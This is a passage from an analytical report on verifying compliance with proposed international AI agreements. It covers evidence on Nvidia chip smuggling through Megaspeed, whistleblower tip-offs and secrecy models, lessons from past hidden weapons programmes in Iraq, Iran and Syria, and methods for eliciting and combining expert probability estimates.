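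If the chips in the shipments cost as much on average as the 56 chips, about $30,000 each, the shipments would contain around 440 chips. Adding the 56 gives a total of about 500, while Epoch AI's estimate corresponds to 466,000 chips. C4ADS therefore found roughly one chip for every 900 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered.

Much of this gap comes from the search method. C4ADS counted only chips that a document explicitly mentions, and the procurement records cover public institutions for about six months. A private company that buys smuggled chips has no reason to publish a tender. Even public buyers often list the chips as a small part of a large order. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes a state-owned research academy that acquired four A100s as part of a communications platform. Smugglers also mislabel shipments, which a search by product name would miss.

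C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and it is surely right. But the gap between the 500 chips it documented and Epoch AI's estimate doesn't establish whether the estimate is accurate. If the true total were half the estimate, C4ADS would still have found only about one chip in 450. Dividing the 500 chips by the estimate wouldn't give a real detection rate either, because the estimate is mostly an assumption about detection.

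The documents are better evidence about individual purchases than about totals, but an entry doesn't always mean that a chip arrived. For example, Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded its tender for two A800 data centre chips and ten gaming cards.

### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Subtraction works better for a single company than for the whole world, because the total is smaller. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves a difference of about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. A 2% error in the import count would explain fewer than 3,000 of them.

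Other newspapers' import figures broadly agree with Bloomberg's but overlap with them, so they can't be added together. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* (Swan, Haberman and colleagues, New York Times, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. The Financial Times found that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, imported about $4.6 billion of goods from a single supplier between December 2024 and December 2025. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China* notes that the Financial Times figure doesn't show how many restricted chips, if any, went on to China.

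Investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips were diverted. Swan and colleagues report that a US Commerce Department official who visited the company's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which suggested that someone was shipping it in or out. Indonesian police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 found rows of server racks without their chips, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Both observations are consistent with diversion, but equipment also sits in boxes while a data centre is being fitted out, and an empty rack doesn't show where its chips went.

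Megaspeed can also legally rent chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and it has rented them to Alibaba and others. Evidence that a Chinese company used Megaspeed's chips is therefore not evidence that the chips went to China.

Nvidia's answers have changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in the right place (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

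Bloomberg also found that the number Nvidia gave US officials for chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. These may be the same 50,000 chips that the inventory did not cover. If so, Nvidia could have found every chip on its list because the list left out those 50,000. An inspection requirement also does not guarantee that chips stay out of China. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes an alleged $120 million order large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site check by Nvidia.

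Nvidia now says that it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Commerce and Justice Departments say in a joint statement, reported in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*, that Megaspeed was added to Nvidia's "no sell" list on the same date. But in November 2025, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia, according to trade records that Stanciuc cites. Nvidia says that the Commerce Department has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. At about $45,000 each, the November imports look more like whole chips. They could have come through intermediaries or from orders placed before the ban.

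Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. It has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An audit could help account for the chips if independent inspectors matched serial numbers to physical chips, but a list supplied by the company would add little evidence.

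### From a loan document to a rack in Shanghai

In late November 2026 Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia hardware at a data centre in Shanghai (The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). A Chinese company had offered a server rack as collateral for a loan, and the bank's filings gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had made the rack. The model, a GB300 NVL72, contains 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which require a US licence to ship to China.

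Gigabyte at first refused to name the original buyer. On 30 November it said that it had legally shipped the rack to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, but still did not name the customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). This is good evidence for a register of serial numbers, because the manufacturer already had the record that an investigator needed. But the record stopped at the first sale, and Malaysia's government concedes that it has no specific law to prevent the physical re-export of chips.

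The Shanghai site has links to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted chips there, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center linked to*. The rack shows that restricted chips reached China from Malaysia, but not that they were among Megaspeed's missing 50,000.

Official action has so far added little public evidence. On 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported Speedmatrix's chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Ten days later the US Commerce Department filed a rule restricting exports to seven companies, including Megaspeed and Speedmatrix. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion, but The Star's *Three Malaysia-based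 entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that it does not specify the products or intended recipients. A government can impose such a restriction on much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then appeared at hearings of two congressional committees in one week.

At the House hearing on 1 December, Jensen Huang admitted for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, according to lawmakers cited in The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). He had previously been certain that this was not happening, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). He also testified that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips to China. The Shanghai rack and several criminal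 cases had already shown that smuggling occurs. Huang's admission supports this but does not settle whether Megaspeed diverted chips.

The Senate Banking Committee questioned him two days later. Its chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those documents could show which chips Nvidia's partners sold to Megaspeed and which of those chips Nvidia's inspectors saw. In early December 2026, the public still had no confirmed count of Megaspeed's missing chips and no proof that Megaspeed had sent any to China.

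### From missing chips to a training run

Even proof of diversion would not be proof of undeclared training. Suppose investigators cannot find 50,000 chips that a company imported. For those chips to be carrying out a large hidden run, several more things have to be true. The probabilities here are invented, and each assumes that the previous steps are true:

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of all steps so far |
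|---|---|---|
| Someone diverted the chips, and they are not in an unlisted warehouse | 60% | 60% |
| Enough of them for a large run are working together | 30% | 18% |
| The cluster is running | 80% | 14% |
| It is training one large model | 25% | 4% |

Even then, the run would be undeclared only if someone had a duty to report it, and a company in China training on smuggled chips might not have that duty.

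The second step may be the hardest to establish. One Chinese seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The Chinese research academy acquired only four. Larger orders exist, such as the alleged $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, but even those chips would fall short of the 2,900 H100s needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's reporting threshold, in 100 days.

The Shanghai rack alone is far too small for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's figures for Megaspeed imply about 2.2 H100e per missing chip, so 72 similar chips would equal about 160 H100e and need roughly half a century to complete the run. Local media say the site is designed for up to 800,000 servers, so it could hold many more racks, but its design capacity doesn't show how many servers are there or which chips they contain.

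Missing chips are more useful for setting an upper limit. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips would be about 111,000 H100e, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 26 days if they were all in one well-connected cluster, so the gap is large enough to justify a search. The 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled over two years could in principle complete about 23 such runs simultaneously in 100 days, but they went to an unknown number of buyers, and the estimate doesn't show how large the biggest cluster is.

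Even a complete chip inventory would not rule out undeclared training. A developer could train on chips that it owns openly or rents from a cloud company abroad, and no hardware would be missing. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out such rented computing, which US rules generally permit.

Investigators need to know where missing chips are to determine whether they are being used for training. The loan papers gave the location of the Shanghai rack, so a government could now examine that building's heat and power use. No public record gives a location for the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's inventory.

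## Tip-offs and the record of past hidden weapons programmes

Someone who works at a hidden site could tell investigators both where it is and what its chips are doing. An image, an electricity bill or a customs record usually shows only one of these. But people can lie, guess or repeat a rumour, so the value of a tip-off depends on who gives it. In past searches for secret nuclear and biological weapons, some tip-offs exposed real programmes and others described programmes that did not exist.

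### What makes a tip-off informative

Sources can report only what they are in a position to know. An electrician who wired a data hall could give its location and size but probably couldn't say which model is being trained there, while a researcher on the project might know the model but never have seen the building.

The 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, a US presidential inquiry into intelligence failures, distinguishes two kinds of check on a source. Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent, technically plausible and believable given the access the source claims. The officers who collect the reports have to confirm that the access is real, look into the source's motives and make sure no hostile intelligence service controls the source.

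A second source adds most when neither source knows of the other. Soviet intelligence received the American design for a plutonium bomb from two spies in the Manhattan Project. Getting it from both gave the Soviets confidence that the design would work and was not FBI disinformation, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. An investigator would learn much less from two former employees who had already shared their suspicions with each other.

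Most of the Manhattan Project's spies acted out of political conviction. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, approached a Soviet representative and offered to help. Klaus Fuchs, a communist who had fled the Nazis, later accepted money, but said he did so only to prove his loyalty. Insiders at an AI project might also act out of nationalism, a belief in open source or a desire for money.

Rewards can therefore attract real insiders, but they also attract people with nothing to report. In the earlier worked example, investigators received tip-offs about 10% of hidden sites and 0.5% of innocent ones. If a reward raised those rates to 20% and 2%, they would receive tip-offs about twice as many hidden sites, but the likelihood ratio of each tip-off would fall from 20 to 10.

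Details that investigators can check are useful only if a liar would probably get them wrong. Suppose insiders correctly describe a site's cooling towers 90% of the time, and fabricators do so 80% of the time because the towers are visible in public images. Insiders are then only about 1.1 times as likely as fabricators to give a correct description. If insiders could give a genuine serial number from a rack inside 90% of the time, and fabricators only 1% of the time, insiders would be 90 times as likely to give one.

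### Whistleblowers in proposed AI agreements

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for an international agreement, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. A whistleblower programme would enable staff to report a narrow set of violations privately and reward them for doing so. These violations could include false declarations, hidden sites and undeclared work at known data centres. Inspectors would also interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts.

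Neither method needs new technology, and both have precedents. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, while most of their chip and sensor methods still need research. But they say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing would be, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal those accomplices are. The programmes would also have to protect whistleblowers from their own government, which might be the violator.

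They consider the six layers "largely independent". Independence is plausible between a whistleblower and a security feature in a chip, but less plausible among the three layers that depend on people. A small, loyal staff would produce fewer whistleblowers, fewer slips in interviews and fewer informants for foreign intelligence, so these layers would tend to fail together.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Whistleblowers would help to find existing chips, alongside supply-chain tracking, power monitoring and short-notice inspections. They would also help to enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research. People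 may be the best source of evidence about such research, because developing a new algorithm doesn't require a dedicated building.

Tip-offs about chips are less likely when the compute threshold is low, because a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 H100s, which require far fewer staff than a cluster of 29,000.

### How long a large group can keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives a formula for the chance that a secret comes out. It assumes that each of N people who know the secret has the same small probability p of exposing it in a given year, whether by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. The chance of exposure within t years is then

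1 − e^(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the probability that at least one of the N people leaks in a year.

Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that came out: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee experiment, in which health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. For each one, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it came out, which gives a minimum value of p.

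| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09×10^-6 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20×10^-6 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45×10^-4 |

Grimes used the lowest value, about four leaks per million people per year, to be generous to the people keeping the secret. For a secret AI project known to 2,000 people, the formula gives these results:

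| Leaks per person per year | Chance of exposure in 100 days | Chance of exposure in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.09×10^-6 (PRISM) | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 2.45×10^-4 (FBI forensics) | 10% | 69% |
| 4.09×10^-4 (100 times the PRISM rate) | 14% | 81% |

A more natural formula, 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t), would give 91% instead of 81% in the last row. Grimes's formula gives less because it uses φ, a probability that can't exceed 1, as if it were the average number of leaks per year. Even if everyone were certain to talk, Grimes's formula would give only a 63% chance of exposure in the first year. At low leak rates, the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

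The highest rate in the table is plausible. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM are the NSA's entire staff, and Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that only hundreds or even tens of people may have really known. If the number was 300, Grimes's own method gives a leak rate 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledges deliberately choosing headcounts that are probably too high. But at the rate they produce, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have only a 4% chance of coming out in ten years, which is hard to reconcile with Grimes's conclusion that conspiracies of this size "quickly become untenable".

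Robbins also points out an error in how the paper treats groups that shrink as members die or leave. Its curves for the probability of exposure eventually fall, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaces the formula for such groups with one that adds up the risk over time, and a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected version. The correction does not change the results for groups of constant size.

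The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so three that did can't show how often secrets last. Using only exposed cases makes the estimated leak rate too high, while the inflated headcounts make it too low. Since nobody knows which effect is larger, the estimate of four in a million is not reliable even as a minimum.

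The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took great risks to expose PRISM. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Hagen thinks this goes slightly too far, since all three worked inside the institutions, but agrees that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people could find out its secret.

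Hagen adds that many secrets have to last only until the plan has succeeded. A training run might need to stay secret for only a few months. Some leaks, including confessions, also have no effect because nobody can tell whether to believe them.

Grimes's three cases are all public exposures, but a government checking an agreement needs only a private report. Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, and the project's leaders did not know the extent of the spying. A safe private channel might raise the leak rate well above any in the table, but there are no data on the size of the effect.

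### Iraq before 1991: a programme that analysts missed

In November 1990, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to the WMD Commission, they based this judgment on not having detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the Gulf War a few months later, they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

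Iraq had been trying several ways to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. By 1990 it had built four centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that do this, two of them with foreign help and imported rotors. The agencies had treated their failure to find a programme as evidence that none was far advanced. That inference would have been reasonable if their detection rate had been high, but they had no good measure of it.

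Trade evidence later helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. In early 1995, UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that the country had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its civilian laboratories could use. That August, Hussein Kamil, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had produced large quantities of biological agents before the war.

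Wasil and colleagues' suggestion for chip imports relies on the same comparison. But in Iraq the comparison came seven years after the 1988 imports, when UN inspectors had unusual powers inside a defeated country.

### Why the IAEA began to look for undeclared sites

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that the nuclear material a country had declared was where it was supposed to be. Iraq did some of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research complex that inspectors visited regularly, so they could account for the declared material and still miss the programme.

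The IAEA responded by checking whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. It began to swab surfaces, because single particles of uranium or plutonium can reveal how a building was used years earlier. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a country declares much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

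For each country, IAEA staff compare the declaration with satellite images, trade data, scientific publications, information from other governments and inspectors' own findings. They consider each way the country could obtain material for a weapon and look for discrepancies, such as imported equipment with no declared use. If they find one, they ask the country about it, and if the answers are unsatisfactory, they request access. They state their conclusion in words rather than as a probability, which is what the nuclear Bayesian networks described earlier produce.

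An early test came in 1992, when samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and US satellite images pointed to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold the waste. The IAEA asked to inspect the sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its obligations. The samples and the images were useful together because burying a waste tank could hide it from satellites but wouldn't change the chemistry of a sample taken elsewhere.

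An AI agreement could copy this procedure without assigning a number to every sign. Inspectors could compare declared data centres with chip sales, power records and images, then ask about anything the declarations did not explain. A refusal to give access would also be evidence, but only weak evidence, because states also refuse access to protect ordinary military secrets.

### Iraq in 2002: aluminium tubes

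US analysts had underestimated Iraq once and were determined not to do so again. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Most agencies saw Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes as "compelling evidence" of this.

The tubes could have served as centrifuge rotors or as bodies for small artillery rockets. The Department of Energy, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA thought they were for rockets. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that rockets were the best explanation and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

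The agencies that got it wrong mainly asked whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge. Whether they would work affects the detection rate, but the strength of the evidence depended just as much on how likely Iraq was to buy such tubes for rockets. The WMD Commission explains that Iraq had used tubes of the same alloy, dimensions and wall thickness in its rockets in 1996, and had declared the alloy to the IAEA. Fourteen other countries also used the alloy in rockets. The likelihood ratio of the purchase should therefore have been fairly close to 1.

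Army intelligence analysts, whom the CIA treated as the experts on conventional weapons, said it was "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. They did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rockets, although the Department of Energy had published them for other agencies a year earlier. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

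A Senate inquiry also concluded that the information available before the war pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. So in this case analysts had the evidence they needed to estimate a false alarm rate.

The manufacturing tolerances did look suspicious, because Iraq had asked for tighter ones than its earlier rockets had needed while also accepting cruder tubes made at home. The Iraq Survey Group put this down largely to bureaucracy and fear. Engineers under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets had tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong. Innocent buyers can behave strangely for reasons that outsiders would not guess, so odd purchases may turn out to be false alarms more often than an analyst would expect.

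### Iraq in 2002: the source called Curveball

The October 2002 estimate also stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make them. The claim about the laboratories rested almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who had begun talking to a foreign intelligence service by early 2000. That service passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had distributed almost 100 reports from him by September 2001.

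Nobody in the US government had confirmed that he had access to what he described. The foreign intelligence service refused to let American officers question him, and the part of the DIA that distributed his reports thought it was responsible only for passing them on. CIA analysts found him convincing because his descriptions were detailed and technically plausible. One CIA officer objected that some of his knowledge could have come from public sources, and that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described.

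His motives were also questionable. The same officer noted that the source's reporting had improved over time, then declined once he had secured the right to stay in his new country. Another foreign service told the CIA in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he reported.

A hundred reports from one person are hardly stronger evidence than one, unless the later reports add details that someone can check. Similarly, a hundred heat images of the same site add little to the first.

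Three other sources each provided one report that seemed to confirm Curveball's story. The CIA and a foreign service had already judged one of them a fabricator, but his report stayed in circulation because the DIA never recalled it. The estimate nevertheless cited multiple sources for the laboratories, which hid how much it relied on Curveball. Another of the three sources withdrew his claims in 2003.

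The one firm check on his story failed. Satellite images of the site he described showed a wall across the path that the mobile laboratories supposedly used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. They also took years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

This reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability. If an open path would have made the story more likely, a blocked path must make it less likely. Concealment can weaken the effect of a failed search, but the failure is evidence for the programme only if failure is more likely when the programme exists.

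Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003, unaware that some people inside the CIA doubted Curveball. The Iraq Survey Group later found no mobile laboratories. Two captured trailers that had seemed to match his descriptions were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA formally withdrew his reporting in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

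### Natanz: a tip-off that held up

In August 2002, two months before the estimate on Iraq, an exile group called the National Council of Resistance of Iran announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities near Natanz and Arak. The group wanted to bring down the Iranian government, so it had a motive to exaggerate. It also described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel, which was not quite right.

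But it had given a location that anyone could check. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of large underground halls at Natanz and concluded that the site was probably for enriching uranium. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. They found a pilot plant with working centrifuges, and halls meant for more than 50,000 of them.

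The tip-off was accurate about the site's location but less accurate about its purpose, which inspectors established. Accounts differ on whether the exiles found the site themselves or were told about it by an intelligence service, and US officials said they already knew about it. The exiles' announcement and the American assessment may therefore not have been two separate pieces of evidence.

Iran did not clearly violate its obligations by building Natanz in secret, because its arrangements with the IAEA at the time required it to provide design information only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Inspectors later found clearer breaches when they learned that Iran had failed to report imported uranium and tests of centrifuges with nuclear material. An AI agreement that required states to report only the start of a training run would similarly let them build computing facilities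 without reporting them.

### Al Kibar: a reactor with no outward signs

*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) traces signs of secret nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea back to about 1997. By 2003, US intelligence officials judged from the people involved that the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know where the work was being done. In 2005 they received indications of a project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. They then searched satellite images and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates, close to Al Kibar.

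The building looked ordinary from above, and images alone could not show what it was. No large power supply, ventilation or cooling system was visible, and Syria had added thin walls and a false roof that hid a shape like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. Analysts tied the photographs to that building by matching the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images. The interior photographs showed a reactor vessel and an arrangement of tubes like those at Yongbyon. Only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years.

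Unlike the analysts of the aluminium tubes, the officials also considered what they would see if the site had an innocent purpose. There were no power lines for a power station and no pipes for irrigation, and the reactor was poorly suited to research.

They gave President Bush four conclusions, each with its own level of confidence:

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
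| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear work | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, rising later |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low |

The last rating, "low confidence", reflected how little direct evidence they had, not a belief that a weapons programme was unlikely. They told the president that they believed there was one, because they saw no other use for the plutonium. But they had found no plant in the area for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and no work on a weapon.

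Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syria then demolished the ruins and buried the site, but this work exposed concrete structures that matched the photographs. The United States published its account the following April, partly to put pressure on Syria, North Korea and Iran, so the briefing was not a neutral source. VOA reported that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, promised to investigate the claims and noted that Syria had been obliged to report the planning and construction of any nuclear facility. Inspectors later found uranium particles at the site, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

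A search for hidden AI training could produce the same uneven confidence. Photographs of racks and serial numbers might prove that a building contains thousands of AI chips, but they would give little evidence about whether those chips were training a model and none about the size of any training run.

### What carries over to AI

The aluminium tubes are a closer parallel to AI chips than the reactor. A reactor suited to making plutonium has few innocent explanations, but companies buy AI chips by the million for lawful uses. An operator can use the same cluster to answer customers' questions one week and train an undeclared model the next.

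Nuclear work also leaves evidence behind, such as the uranium particles that remained at Al Kibar after Syria flattened the building. AI training leaves no comparable residue, because its pattern of power use stops when the run does and its operators can erase the logs and reassign the chips.

The combination of tip-off, image and inspection used at Natanz carries over better to AI computing. A tip-off can reduce a search of a whole country to one building, and an image can confirm that the building exists. But US intelligence identified Syria's reactor six years after construction began in about 2001, shortly before it was ready to run. A developer could build a large data centre and finish a 100-day training run in much less time.

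These cases can't establish a detection rate, because nobody knows how many programmes were never found. Of the three real programmes described here, outsiders exposed two during construction and missed Iraq's before the war, which is a rate of two in three. One more programme that nobody ever found would reduce that to one in two, and three more would make it one in three. The cases are also famous ones rather than a random sample.

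False alarms are also missing from the record. The United States could be sure that Iraq had no weapons programme only after it had occupied the country and questioned the people who would have run one. Most suspicions are never tested this way, so a wrongly suspected country can remain under suspicion for decades, and analysts may count it as having successfully hidden a programme.

Looking only at old programmes would reduce the bias. A programme from the 1970s has had half a century to be exposed by a change of government, an opened archive or a retired engineer, so fewer programmes from that time are likely to remain unknown. Researchers could list the programmes now known from that period and check what foreign intelligence services believed about each one at the time. The results would still describe nuclear programmes from before commercial satellite imagery, and large-scale AI training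 is too recent for a similar study.

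## Expert estimates: how they are obtained, combined and tested

Too few hidden AI projects have been discovered to calculate rates from, so most of the numbers in a calculation about undeclared training have to come from experts. Engineers can measure how often a probe detects training on a chip they have access to, but not how often a satellite search finds a site whose owner is hiding it, or how likely a particular government is to cheat. Epoch AI's figure for the share of chip smuggling that is discovered was an educated guess, and many of the probability tables in the nuclear networks came from expert opinion.

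Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting numerical estimates from experts. It ensures that they all answer the same question and records how each of them reached an answer, but it can't add to what they know.

### From a question to a set of numbers

One widely used procedure is the IDEA protocol, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop that followed it. Six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy estimated the chance that the US government will lead the project that builds the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. The same steps would apply to questions about hidden training.

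The organisers asked participants to assume that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. A company's training run would not count just because the president received daily reports on it and could have halted it.

The question "Is country X secretly training AI?" would need to be more precise, because one expert might think of a hidden site and another of an unreported run at a known one. A better question is whether, by a given date, anyone in country X will have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without reporting it within 30 days of starting.

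Experts also need a common set of evidence. The workshop's organisers compiled 35 American innovations in five groups and counted how many in each group came from government-led projects. The shares ranged from 23% for past AI developments to 78% for very expensive projects. With the five groups weighted equally, a simple statistical model gave a 59% chance of a government-led AI project, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. An evidence pack on a suspected data centre might instead contain the number of similar sites nearby and the outcome of past inspections, and should identify which reports share an original source.

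Each participant then made a private estimate and typed in their reasons. The organisers revealed everyone's answers only after this, and under pseudonyms, so that nobody could simply follow the most senior person. Participants could revise their answers at this point and again after seeing the historical data, which the organisers had held back. They then took part in a facilitated discussion and made a final private estimate. The organisers chose IDEA over the older Delphi method because IDEA doesn't require the group to agree on one probability.

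The final estimates averaged 34%, with the forecasters averaging 28% and the policy specialists 40%. To check consistency, participants also estimated the chances of five kinds of government-led project, which should add up to their total estimate. The sum matched the total exactly for seven of the eleven participants, differed by one percentage point for three, and differed by eight points for one.

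The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Because an interval around the probability of a single event is hard to interpret, the organisers defined it as the range that should contain the answer of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information. They averaged the lower and upper ends separately, which can hide disagreement. If one expert gives 1–10% and another gives 60–90%, the average interval is about 31–50%, which contains no value that either considers plausible. Anyone using the result should therefore also look at the individual answers.

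Discussion had little effect. The organisers report that first and final estimates were closely aligned (R² = 0.9). R² would also be high if every participant had moved by the same amount, so it mainly shows that participants with higher first estimates also gave higher final ones. The historical model's 59% doesn't seem to have changed the group's estimates much either. Participants pointed out that AI might develop too fast for the government to launch a project in time, and that the government might prefer to leave the work to private companies.

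### Combining 2%, 10% and 40%

Suppose three experts give probabilities of 2%, 10% and 40% that a country has a hidden site. Their ordinary average is about 17%. The other common method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

(0.0204 × 0.111 × 0.667)^(1/3) ≈ 0.115

Odds of 0.115 correspond to a probability of about 10%.

Averaging the probabilities makes sense if one of the experts has the right view of the world and nobody knows which. It also suits a question with parts, because if each expert's probabilities for the parts add up to their probability for the whole, the averages do too. In the workshop, the averages for the five kinds of government-led project were 14%, 9%, 4%, 4% and 3%, which add up to the overall 34%. Geometric means of odds would not generally add up like this.

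The geometric mean is easier to defend if the experts have seen much the same evidence and each has misread its strength by a different factor. Some would have overestimated the odds and others underestimated them, and multiplying the estimates lets these errors cancel. But the method is very sensitive to answers near zero. If the first expert said 0.01% instead of 2%, the ordinary average would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 2%. An answer of exactly zero would make the result zero, whatever the other experts said.

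Neither average is right if each expert holds separate evidence. If all three started from a base rate of 5% and then saw independent signs, the analyst should express each expert's move from 5% as a likelihood ratio and multiply the ratios, as Bayes' rule requires.

| What the analyst believes about the experts | Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| One is right, but nobody knows which | Average the probabilities | 17% |
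| They read the same evidence with different errors | Geometric mean of the odds | 10% |
| They started at 5% and saw independent evidence | Multiply the likelihood ratios | 35% |

Analysts need the experts' written reasons to choose how to combine their estimates. If one expert's 40% came from an unpublished tip-off and another's 2% from a satellite search that found nothing, the estimates rest on separate evidence, and averaging them would discard information.

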